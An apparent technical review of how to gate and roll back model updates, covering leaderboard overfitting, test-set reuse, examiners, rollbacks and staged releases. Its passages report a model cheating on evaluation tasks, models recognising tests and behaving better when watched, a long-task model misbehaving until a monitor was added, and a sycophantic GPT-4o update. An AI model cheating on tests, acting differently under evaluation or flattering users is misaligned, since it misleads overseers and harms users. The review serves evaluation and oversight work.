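Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If a submission beats the team's best score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 2 points, a team can see at most about 50 improvements however often it submits, which limits what it can learn about the hidden answers. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number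 of submissions instead of with its square root.

A second version of the Ladder requires a submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of their paired difference, rather than by a fixed step. This corresponds to a significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt call the rule a heuristic because it ignores repeated testing and the influence of earlier scores on later submissions. They replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary competition. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

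A gate that requires every candidate to beat the best version by a set amount already works much like the Ladder. A retention check with a margin works differently because a candidate can pass it without improving. The number of passes is therefore unlimited, and each one can carry information into the next update. Parallel searches weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor submits from.

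*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because developers who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder. Automated searches on small test sets have overfitted more. Gao and colleagues let an agent edit its memory and its choice of documents, using the same 20 examples to propose edits and to judge them. The average score on those examples rose by 24.4 points, but the score on 100 other examples did not rise as much. *SAGE* (2026) reports that edits accepted by luck on a small validation set fail to carry over to the test set.

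Stricter thresholds do not fully solve this. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), accepting any update that scored higher on 16 fresh questions lowered accuracy on other questions by an average of 0.47 points per decision. Calibrated thresholds avoided that loss when each decision used fresh questions, but produced no gain across full runs that reused one set of questions.

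### The price of a visible verdict in ease.ml/ci

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many test labels a gate needs if developers can see its verdicts. Continuous integration is the software practice of testing every change automatically before merging it. Their system does this for machine-learning models and lets an operator write conditions from three quantities: the new model's accuracy $n$, the old model's accuracy $o$, and the share of predictions $d$ on which the two differ. For example,

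$$n - o > 0.02 \pm 0.01$$

requires a gain of 2 points, measured to within 1 point. The operator also sets the reliability, the number of candidates the test set must serve, and what to do when the measurement is too close to call. One mode rejects such candidates to avoid false acceptances. The other accepts them to avoid false rejections.

The calculation assumes that the developer never sees the test questions and chooses each candidate only from the starting model and the past verdicts. After $H$ verdicts there are at most $2^H$ possible histories, each leading to its own candidate. The test set has to be reliable for all of them, because nobody knows in advance which history will occur. If the verdicts stay hidden, there are only $H$ candidates to cover. For a condition on the new model's accuracy alone, with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a permitted risk $\delta$ for the whole run, Hoeffding's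 inequality gives

$$N_{\text{shown}} = \frac{H\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table gives the number of labels for 32 candidates with 99.99% reliability.

| Condition | Tolerance | Verdicts hidden | Verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's accuracy exceeds a fixed level | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| New model's accuracy exceeds a fixed level | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
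| New model beats the old one by a set amount | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| New model beats the old one by a set amount | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Showing the verdicts multiplies the number of labels by about 2.5 in these examples, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. For 64 candidates, the first row would need about 2,670 labels with the verdicts hidden and 10,710 with them shown. ZayxShawn makes the related point that a larger reused test set only postpones the problem. One reused set still needs far fewer labels than a new set for every candidate, which would take about 81,000 labels in the first row for 32 candidates.

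Hiding the verdict helps an automatic gate less than these figures suggest. In the hidden mode, ease.ml/ci accepts every change and emails the result to someone outside the development team, so it monitors changes without blocking any. When a gate acts on its verdicts, the next consolidation step starts from the model the gate kept, so the verdict affects the next candidate even if no person reads it.

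A middle option shows the verdicts but retires the test set after the first pass. Until then every verdict has been "fail", so only one history is possible at each step, and the set needs no more labels than in the hidden mode. This option suits gates that mark rare milestones. In the first row, two such sets need fewer labels than one set with visible verdicts, but three need more, so the option saves labels only if, of the 32 candidates, the gate accepts at most one before the last.

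Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by using the fact that successive models usually agree. If at most 10% of predictions change, a tolerance of 1 point requires about 29,000 labels with hidden verdicts and 67,000 with visible ones. People also need to label only the items on which the models differ. The paper gives 2,188 labels per candidate, or about three hours of work at five seconds each, but that figure covers a single comparison. With the allowance for 32 visible verdicts, the same formula gives about 6,800. Checking a long answer from a language model also takes much more than five seconds.

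The researchers demonstrated three versions of the gate on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text, using 5,509 test items. All three versions kept the seventh model rather than the eighth, in line with the models' test accuracy. But the developers saw none of the gate's verdicts while building the models, so the demonstration tests the decision rule, not the protection against developers who react to the verdicts.

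### An examiner separate from the learner

Schröder's main experiments paired a model whose weights change with a separate examiner. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, wrote short programs in Lua and predicted what each would print. When it mispredicted a program's output in at least one of four attempts, the system added the program and its true output to the training data. In each of three rounds, the system trained a new adapter from the original model on all the data collected so far. Schröder repeated the whole process four times with different random seeds.

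The learner's own gate used a development set of 400 programs and a retention set of 300. It advanced every candidate with a positive net gain on the development set. It recorded whether the gain was statistically significant but did not require it, and Schröder concludes that it "filtered nothing". Three of the 12 accepted gains were not significant. In an earlier series with the same kind of gate, six of 12 were not, and two accepted candidates did not improve significantly on the exam, one of them with 18 wins and 28 losses. But requiring significance would have wrongly rejected a candidate that had 25 wins and 19 losses on the development set and 99 wins and 55 losses on the exam.

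The examiner was a second program that held an exam of 889 Lua programs. The learner sent it each candidate and a list of the programs in its training and development data, and got nothing back during the run. The examiner loaded every model itself, removed exam items that matched the list, and compared each candidate with its predecessor. After the run, it released signed totals without the questions or the results on individual items. This kept the learner from training on the exam or changing its grades, but the exam file was public, so the separation depended on the learner's code never opening it.

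The same people operated both programs, and they had used the same exam in three earlier series of experiments. They wrote down the success criterion before each series began, but chose each new design after seeing the totals from the previous series, so the verdicts still influenced the search through their choices. To check the result, Schröder had the examiner generate a fresh exam of 2,340 programs after the final series ended. The table gives averages over the four repetitions.

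| Model | Training programs | Reused exam | Fresh exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 24.6% | 16.7% |

Round 1 brought the largest gain of the three rounds on the reused exam, but a gain of only 0.4 points on the fresh exam, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.3. Rounds 2 and 3 gained 5.0 and 2.9 points on the fresh exam, and both intervals were above zero. The model did learn, but its scores on the reused exam rose a round too early.

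The main cause was probably how the old exam's questions were chosen, rather than their reuse. The original model had failed all of them, so the exam could show gains but almost no losses. On the fresh exam, after round 1, accuracy fell by 37.1 points on the questions the original model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points on the much larger number it had missed. An exam containing only the missed questions would have shown a gain. An operator who builds a gate's test suite from the incumbent's failures will create the same bias in favour of every candidate.

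Before the final series, the examiner compared the original model with itself, but this did not expose the bias. The model gave the same answers both times, so the examiner found no differences. The smaller gains in rounds 2 and 3 could partly reflect overfitting to the old exam, but the fresh exam also used 78 program templates instead of 25, so comparing the two exams can't separate these causes.

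The conclusion also depended on the scoring rule. Under the rule fixed in advance, which treated the 889 questions as independent, all four repetitions succeeded on the old exam. When the analysis accounted for questions built from the same template, only one or two did. Results on the fresh exam also failed to meet their preset criteria, which required a gain in every round. A developer who picked the rule afterwards could have reported either success or failure from the same answers.

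### A confirm set used more than once

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that uses a held-out set to decide whether to accept each edit to an agent. The loop edits the agent's prompts and its methods for finding and ordering old conversations, but doesn't change the weights of the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions come from LongMemEval-S, a 500-question test of memory over long chat histories.

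Each run uses 50 questions for optimisation and 100 others for confirmation. The system diagnoses the agent's failures on the first set, and a language model writes an edit to correct the most common kind. The edit has to reduce those failures without lowering the overall score on the 50 questions. The system then tests the edit on the 100 confirmation questions, and the edit passes if the score there doesn't fall.

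Over five runs, the language model proposed 44 edits. One failed a code check, 27 failed on the optimisation set, and only two of the remaining 16 failed on the confirmation set. Most rejections therefore came before the confirmation set, although the paper's abstract credits this held-out gate with rejecting many overfitted candidates. A confirmation set that rejects few candidates may still be useful, but this one also accepted edits that brought no gain. Its threshold was zero, while Nakajima estimates that the agent's score varies by 2 to 4 points between repeated runs.

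Final gains on the confirmation questions were 8, 6, 5, 10 and 1 points. In the last run, the system accepted six edits, and the paper reports gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points after five of them. These appear to be gains over the original agent, although Nakajima describes each as the gain over the version just before. In both runs with a full list of gains, the last figure equals the total gain over the original agent, with the same numbers of fixed and broken answers. If so, most of the improvement in the last run had disappeared by the end, and the gate accepted an edit that lost about 9 points against the incumbent because the result still matched the original agent.

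Nakajima reports the final gain of 1 point rather than the peak of 9, since choosing the best version afterwards would favour a lucky result. The other final figures are probably still somewhat too high, because the same questions were used to select the edits and measure the gain. Nakajima proposes measuring the gain on a third set of questions, kept separate from the other two. He also proposes a rule to stop when gains level off, but the idea came from the same five runs, so only new runs can show whether it works.

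### Models that react to the test

Even when the test questions are new and hidden, the gate can wrongly accept an update if the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, or behaves well only when it recognises a test. In both cases, the score depends on the test as well as the model's ability.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The model attempted over 100 programming tasks, and METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how to score those attempts:

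| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

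If a gate required a time horizon of 16 hours, the scoring rule would decide whether this model passed. The operator therefore has to set the rule before testing, and should track the cheating rate separately with its own limit. Counting cheating as failure is cautious when the gate tests for useful skill, but not when it tests for a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated on a task may also have been able to do it honestly.

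Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, a rise this large can bias a comparison between two versions. Suppose both versions behave badly in 5% of cases when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. If the incumbent recognises 2% of tests and the candidate 20.6%, their measured failure rates are 4.9% and 4.0%. The gate would record a safety gain although both versions behave the same way in use.

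Testing both versions on the same questions doesn't remove this bias, because the update changed how often the model recognises a test. An operator can estimate how often the model recognises tests before and after each update, and treat a rise as a reason to distrust an improved safety score, though these estimates include only the recognition that the operator can detect.

### What each remedy stops and costs

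| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions for each decision | Reuse of leaked questions and past verdicts | Recognition of tests | New answers for every candidate |
| Hidden results | Searches guided by detailed scores | The information in the accept or reject decision | Developers can't see what went wrong |
| Separate examiner | Access by the learner to questions and grades | Developers who adapt to the totals | A second system and staff to run it |
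| Rotating tests | Unlimited fitting to one set | Fitting between rotations | Retesting the incumbent on each new set |
| Checks in live use | Reliance on tests that differ from real work | Rare failures and errors that users don't notice | Exposure of users to a bad update |

Even with these measures, developers can change a threshold after seeing a result, unless a rule written in advance delays any change until the next candidate is tested on new questions.

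Fresh questions protect best against both leaks and fitting to past verdicts, but how hard they are to produce depends on the subject. A program can generate thousands of Lua exercises and run them to get the answers, but medical or legal questions need experts. Questions made from old templates can have new wording but test little that is new. Correcting for reuse, as TRUST does, requires fewer labels but relies on an assumed limit on how much reuse inflates scores.

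For most operators, three separate test sets are a reasonable compromise. Developers can study their results on the development set in full. On the gate set, they learn only whether an update was accepted or rejected, and the operator retires the set after a number of verdicts fixed in advance. Retired questions can join the development set, as in ease.ml/ci. The operator doesn't use the audit set to accept or reject updates, but runs it rarely to check whether gains on the gate set are real. If scores have risen 10 points on the gate set since the last audit but only 3 on the audit set, the gate set needs new questions, even if every acceptance followed the rules. The audit set also becomes less reliable if developers redesign the system in response to each audit.

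Rotating tests should supplement the frozen anchor suite, not replace it. As with any new suite, each rotating set must also be run on the incumbent and a saved early version.

A separate examiner gives stronger protection if it belongs to another organisation, but its arrangement with the developer can still limit its independence. METR received confidential information for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. An outside examiner also needs access to the exact weights users will get, and a list of the training data to check for leaked test questions.

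Checks in live use are the most direct protection against a model that behaves differently in tests, because the requests are real. They also reveal errors on subjects the test suite didn't cover. But real requests have no answer key, and users may not report a mistake that the model states confidently. An operator can limit the harm by first sending the candidate a small share of traffic, though rare failures then take longer to find. At 1,000 relevant requests a day, a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 would occur about once every ten days, and someone would still have to recognise it.

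## What happens after a rejection

If a gate rejects a candidate before anyone has used it, the operator only has to restore the previous model. If a bad model passes and the fault appears later, the operator also has to deal with everything the bad model did in the meantime.

### What a rollback requires

| Saved item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and any separate adapter | The operator can't restore the incumbent |
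| Optimiser state | Further training starts with momentum from the rejected run |
| Data record, with the order of examples and the random seeds | Nobody can trace or reproduce the damage |
| Test results for each question | The operator has to retest the incumbent before a paired comparison |
| Serving settings | The restored weights give different answers |

The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns errors into weight changes. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the weights take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the averages take another 64 gigabytes at four bytes each. An operator who starts every consolidation step with a fresh optimiser doesn't need to save the averages.

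Restoring a saved copy of the model works better than reversing the arithmetic of training. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) shows how to undo one AdamW step, but the method needs the gradient from that step, and a consolidation step may contain thousands of AdamW steps. *ZOCheck* (2026), which describes a backup system for fine-tuning, states that exact recovery requires the same operations in the same order, because rounding errors depend on that sequence.

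A data record takes much less space than the weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on deleting data from trained models, logs the random seed, learning rate and step number for each small batch in 32 bytes and keeps the list of examples in a separate file. A million batches would need 32 megabytes plus that list. The record is most useful when a fault appears late. For example, returning from version 9 to version 5 also removes the good updates in between, but the operator can use the record to rerun them without the bad batch. These reruns produce new candidates, which must go through the gate again.

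Restoring the weights may not restore the model's behaviour. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), which describes a language model with external memory, lists other parts that have to match, including the tokenizer, the retrieval index and the rules for choosing and ending an answer. It also points out that restoring an older memory snapshot doesn't undo changes to the weights. If an update moves notes from external memory into the weights and then deletes the notes, rolling back only the weights loses the knowledge they contained.

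### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback doesn't recall an email, reverse a payment or remove faulty code that someone has already merged. An operator whose model takes actions therefore needs a log of which version took each one.

Text that the bad version wrote is harder to deal with, because it may end up in the next batch of training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that they prompted a model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait.

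Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect in ordinary prose. They told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. An operator therefore can't rely on reading the data to find traits it carries from a bad version. Testing the next candidate only for the original fault may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also transfer.

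These experiments used traits set by a prompt, so the damage from a bad consolidation step may spread less easily than those traits did. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, but that gives little reassurance to an operator who consolidates with adapters. The safest course is to label all stored text with the model version that wrote it and leave the withdrawn version's text out of training.

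Data from a discarded version can still be valuable when something other than the model judges the result. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robot-control model built for a folding competition. Four times, its developer deliberately returned to a checkpoint several days old and trained it on everything collected since, including data from the newer versions. The paper reports that this reliably freed the model from habits it had settled into during continuous training, but gives no controlled comparison.

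### What to try next

Discarding the batch makes sense when the model has little to gain from it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically fine-tunes small language models. On CLINC150, a test of sorting user requests by intent, the second version of a model scored 98.5%, down from 99.3%, so the system restored the first version and stopped. On a 500-question test, that drop would be four answers and could easily be noise. But the first version already scored 99.3%, so the operator had little to gain from another attempt.

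A smaller step keeps part of the update. If the incumbent has weights $\theta$ and the candidate $\theta'$, the operator can test

$$\theta_s = \theta + s(\theta' - \theta), \qquad 0 < s < 1,$$

without any further training. For an adapter, this means adding $sBA$ instead of $BA$. Half the weight change doesn't necessarily cause half the damage or preserve half the gain, so the operator has to test the result like any other candidate.

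Mixing in old data, or replay, helped a lot in *In-Cell Learning*, so it is the natural response to a failed retention check. It requires another training run, and the added examples can also do harm. For example, safety examples made Mistral refuse two-thirds of difficult harmless requests.

The operator can locate the cause of a rejection by splitting the batch and testing each half. If one of 64 documents does all the damage, six rounds of halving will find it, provided each test is reliable. But if the damage comes from the total amount of change, both halves may pass separately but fail when combined, so the operator also has to test them together.

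A person should decide what happens next if the candidate fails a severe safety check, if repeated repairs fail, or if the measured loss may be intended, as when an update replaces an outdated fact. The reviewer can correct a faulty test or send back the data, but shouldn't change the margin for the current candidate.

An operator can reduce the resources these choices require by running a short trial first. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) trains a temporary copy of the incumbent on a small budget and classifies the result as pass, fail or inconclusive. A pass leads to full training, and a failure ends the attempt. An inconclusive result leads to full training only if the system has reserved enough budget for it; otherwise the incumbent stays.

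Keeping a record of rejected updates can also prevent repeated mistakes. *SkillOpt* (2026), which edits an agent's written instructions but not its weights, stores each rejected edit with the drop in score it caused, so that later proposals can avoid similar edits. The operator should collect this feedback on the development set so that later proposals are not fitted to the gate's questions.

### How retries weaken the gate

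Suppose a batch can't produce a good update, but each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of $r$ attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.95^r,$$

which is 40% for ten attempts and approaches 100% if the operator never stops. The acceptances also become less trustworthy. In the table, half of all batches produce good updates, which pass 80% of the time, and the rest produce bad ones, which pass 5% of the time. The retries don't fix anything.

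| Attempt | Share of acceptances on this attempt that are good | Chance that a bad batch has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 5% |
| 2 | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 41% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | Almost none | 40% |

Most good batches pass in the first two attempts, so an acceptance on the third is more likely to be a mistake than a success. A retry is more likely to succeed if it removes the cause of the damage, but the operator needs evidence of the repair before running the threshold check again.

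Attempts that share training data and test questions aren't independent, so the total risk may be below 40%. Reusing the incumbent's saved score can also make attempts dependent. *KARMA* (2026), a system for editing the knowledge files of advertising agents, saves the incumbent's test results and keeps them after a rejection. If the incumbent scored 2 points too low by chance, every later candidate gets the same 2-point advantage. However, retries chosen using the gate's feedback can overfit its questions and raise the risk.

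An operator can set a limit of three attempts and divide the 5% risk among them, allowing about 1.7% for each. Every attempt should count against the run's error budget, even if the operator regards it as a repair of the same update. When a result is inconclusive, testing the update on more questions is better than starting another training run. A betting test such as PACE can continue on fresh questions without raising the risk.

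### One gate for each fact

Whether anything passes a gate can depend on how much the gate accepts or rejects at once. Baranov's February 2026 preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, give an extreme example. *Dual-System Memory Consolidation for Lifelong Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses MEMIT to write each new fact into the model's weights while the model is in use. During "sleep", the system trains a low-rank adapter on the facts so that it can later remove the MEMIT edits and make room for more.

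At first, a gate treated each edit as a whole, and no edit advanced. *Sleeping LLM* (2026) instead tracks each fact separately through four stages, numbered 0 to 3. When the model recalls a fact in chat, that fact moves to the next stage and the system weakens its MEMIT edit, from full strength to 0.5, then 0.1, then zero. In a model with 8 billion weights, 95% of facts reached the last stage.

*Per-Fact Graduated Consolidation Resolves the Capacity Ceiling in Weight-Edited Language Models* (2026) reports full advancement and perfect chat recall with 5, 10, 15 and 20 facts over three sleep cycles, using a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. It also reports that adapter training on this model reduced recall by 37%. If each fact independently had a 63% chance of surviving, an edit with ten facts would pass an all-or-nothing test 1% of the time. In a public post titled *Sleeping LLM*, like the earlier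 preprint, vbaranov87 (2026) adds that one invented fact, "Aria lives in Portland", was the slowest to advance in every run. A gate on the whole edit would delay all the other facts until this one passed.

The improvement can't be credited to the smaller unit alone, because the last preprint also merged the adapter into the model after each cycle and trained the next adapter on the merged model. This lowered the starting training error from 2.91 to 0.62 by the second cycle. The preprint describes earlier attempts to move knowledge into adapters as failures, although *Sleeping LLM* had reported 95% success a week before.

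The test was also small. Even if the four conditions used 50 different facts in total, 50 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The edit for a fact that advances once per cycle reaches zero strength only in the third cycle, so the run was too short to show whether the fact would last without it. Baranov's claim of unbounded lifetime capacity goes far beyond 20 facts. Removing the MEMIT edits frees MEMIT's limited capacity, but the merged adapters still change the same weights, and how much they can hold is unknown.

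Advancing facts one at a time also means that a rejected fact is retried in later cycles. If a model recalls a fact 60% of the time and is tested on it once per cycle, the fact has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three cycles. Testing each fact with several differently worded questions would make a lucky pass less likely.

A fact's gate controls only whether its MEMIT edit is removed. The adapter is trained on several facts and merged into the shared weights, so the operator can't reject one fact's effect on arithmetic or refusals and keep the rest. Per-fact tests can show which facts have transferred, but the operator still needs to test the merged model for general damage.

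### When pruning outruns repair

*Sleep-Wake Memory Convergence in Weight-Edited Language Models* describes a version without adapters. During sleep, it tests the stored facts, rewrites those the model has lost, and prunes some edits. Each repair must leave the outputs for protected facts unchanged. For a weight change $\Delta W$ and the internal inputs $K$ that represent those facts, the condition is

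$$\Delta W K = 0.$$

In one test, repair raised recall of 30 facts from 40% to 100% within four cycles. In another, the system pruned working edits faster than it could replace them, and recall fell from 97% to 46% over ten cycles.

That is an average loss of about 5 points per cycle, so a gate that allowed a drop of up to 6 points from the previous cycle could have accepted all ten. The failure is also a reason for a gate to cover maintenance as well as learning. An operator can prevent this decline by deleting an old edit only after its replacement has passed a recall test, and by keeping a copy until the whole model has passed too.

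### Certifying a safe region of weights

Instead of testing an update after training, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate in advance which weight changes are safe. They look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every model meets an error limit $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta',x,y)\bigr] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $\phi$ measures the error on an example $x$ with correct answer $y$. The simplest region is a box, which gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. Any training method can produce the update, and the system then moves each weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. If there are several earlier tasks, the weights have to stay inside all of their boxes.

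To certify a box, the system calculates the range of outputs that the box allows. If an input is 3 and its weight can lie between 1.9 and 2.1, the output lies between 5.7 and 6.3. If the next weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the range becomes 5.13 to 6.93. The system then assumes the worst case for each example, in which the correct answer gets its lowest possible score and every other answer gets its highest. An optimiser enlarges the box as far as the error limit allows.

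The certificate needs a safety allowance because the examples are only a sample. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of about 3.9 percentage points. Certifying 90% accuracy would therefore require a worst-case accuracy in the box of at least 93.9% on examples that were not used to choose the box. The guarantee would then cover every later update that stays inside the box.

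A rule that an update must keep the model's weights inside a permitted range, or "box", doesn't require the update to teach the model anything, and making no change satisfies it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network to recognise pairs of handwritten digits in sequence. In one experiment, the model reached 20% accuracy on the second task when it had to stay inside a standard box. Accuracy rose to 73%, with large variation between runs, when they used data from that task to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. An operator usually has the new data before training starts, so this kind of preparation is practical, but it means calculating a new box for each update.

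The method is far from certifying a whole language model. In deep networks, the calculated ranges become too wide because they combine worst cases that may not occur together under any single set of weights. Early layers may then have almost no room to change. In the experiments on hate speech and the sentiment of texts in several languages, the researchers kept the large models frozen and certified only a single layer trained on their embeddings, the numerical representations of text that the models produce.

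A gate would still have to check whether the update worked and whether it damaged abilities or safe behaviour outside the certified tasks. It would also have to check for drops in accuracy on the certified tasks, because the guaranteed accuracy can be well below the model's current accuracy. Each additional certified task can shrink the permitted region until it contains no useful update.

### Penalising forgetting during training

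Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, train a model to choose where to store new information. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers. The system attaches adapters to those layers, trains them on the passage and statements derived from it, and merges the result into the weights. While learning to choose, the model tries ten selections for each passage, and each selection earns a reward of

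$$r = A_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(b_s - A_s).$$

$A_t$ is the model's accuracy on questions about the new passage. $A_s$ is its current accuracy on an earlier passage, and $b_s$ is its accuracy on that earlier passage right after learning it. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for forgetting. The system keeps the selection with the highest reward, and after a round of 50 passages it trains the original model to prefer selections that scored well.

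The researchers then tested the method on 100 new passages in sequence, with one selection for each. SEAL is an earlier method for training models to update themselves.

| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, questions only | 28.2% | – |
| SEAL, applied in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Learned selection, no forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
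| Learned selection, with penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, but always updating the last ten layers preserved almost as much. More seriously, the original model answered 28.2% of the questions without seeing the passages. After 100 updates, the best version answered only 20.5% of the questions about earlier passages, so a retention check against the original model would have rejected it.

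The reward can favor bad trades because it averages losses over all the old questions. Suppose the model has learned 40 passages with five questions each. One selection answers two of the five new questions but loses 20 of the 200 old answers, for a reward of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 with $\lambda = 1$. Another answers one new question and loses no old answers, for a reward of 0.20. The system would choose the first, losing 20 old answers to gain one more new one. It also keeps the best of the ten selections even if they all do harm, because it can't leave the weights unchanged.

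Wang and colleagues trained a model on long documents without practice questions, rewarding it for predicting the text better and penalising it for predicting earlier text worse. The model then correctly answered 42.3% of questions about shorter documents and 37.0% about longer ones, compared with 36.5% and 23.0% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. There were only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents, so the gap on the shorter ones is about two questions.

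Neither reward measures safety or general ability, so a gate would have to test both. The selection process can also deteriorate. Wang and colleagues report their main results after two rounds of training, but also ran two more. In a version that chose parts of layers, accuracy fell to 6.7% in the third round. The paper's text describes this version as having the forgetting penalty, which the table contradicts but the main results support. In the version that chose whole layers, accuracy stayed at 36.5% in the fourth round, so a gate that tested only accuracy would not have detected that the model made only five different selections for 100 passages.

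## Gates in company releases and in regulation

An update gate usually scores a candidate on stored questions in a test environment. Before a full release, a company can also try the new version on real requests, on its production servers, and with a small group of users. Each of these steps can expose faults that the stored questions can't. Regulators have a related problem, because a system may have changed several times since they approved it.

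### From an accepted candidate to a full release

| Stage | What the operator does | What it can newly detect | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Runs the candidate on stored questions | Damage to known abilities and known safe behaviours | Requests unlike the questions |
| Shadow running | Sends the candidate copies of live requests, but shows users only the incumbent's answers | Failures on unfamiliar requests, slow answers, crashes | Users' reactions and the rest of the conversation |
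| Small release | Gives the candidate to a small share of users | Reactions, problems in long conversations, results of real actions | Rare failures and faults that users like |
| Full release with monitoring | Gives everyone the candidate and tracks scores and complaints | Rare failures and faults that appear only under full load | Harm that nobody reports or measures |

Shadow running can compare only single replies, because the user's next message responds to the current model's answer. The shadow model also can't take actions as an agent, since the customer would get two emails or two refunds. An operator can get some of the same information by replaying stored requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests drawn from production.

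A small release can be run as an A/B test, which assigns each user a version at random. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of the incumbent's answers and 1.2% of the candidate's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs about 34,000 independent answers from each version. The operator of a popular chatbot collects that many quickly, but a company with a few hundred customers may never do so.

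*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added a monitor that could stop a session. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The replay checked that the known faults were less likely to recur, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of fault because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same failures.

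Companies also stage releases by customer and by ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers gets the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. Staged release limits who can misuse a dangerous ability, but it tests quality less well than an A/B test does, since the selected organisations may use the model very differently from everyone else.

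### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew is the best-documented case of a candidate that passed its numerical tests but should not have shipped. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Developers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one candidate and evaluated it.

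The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

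The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the deployment process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception served more to track progress.

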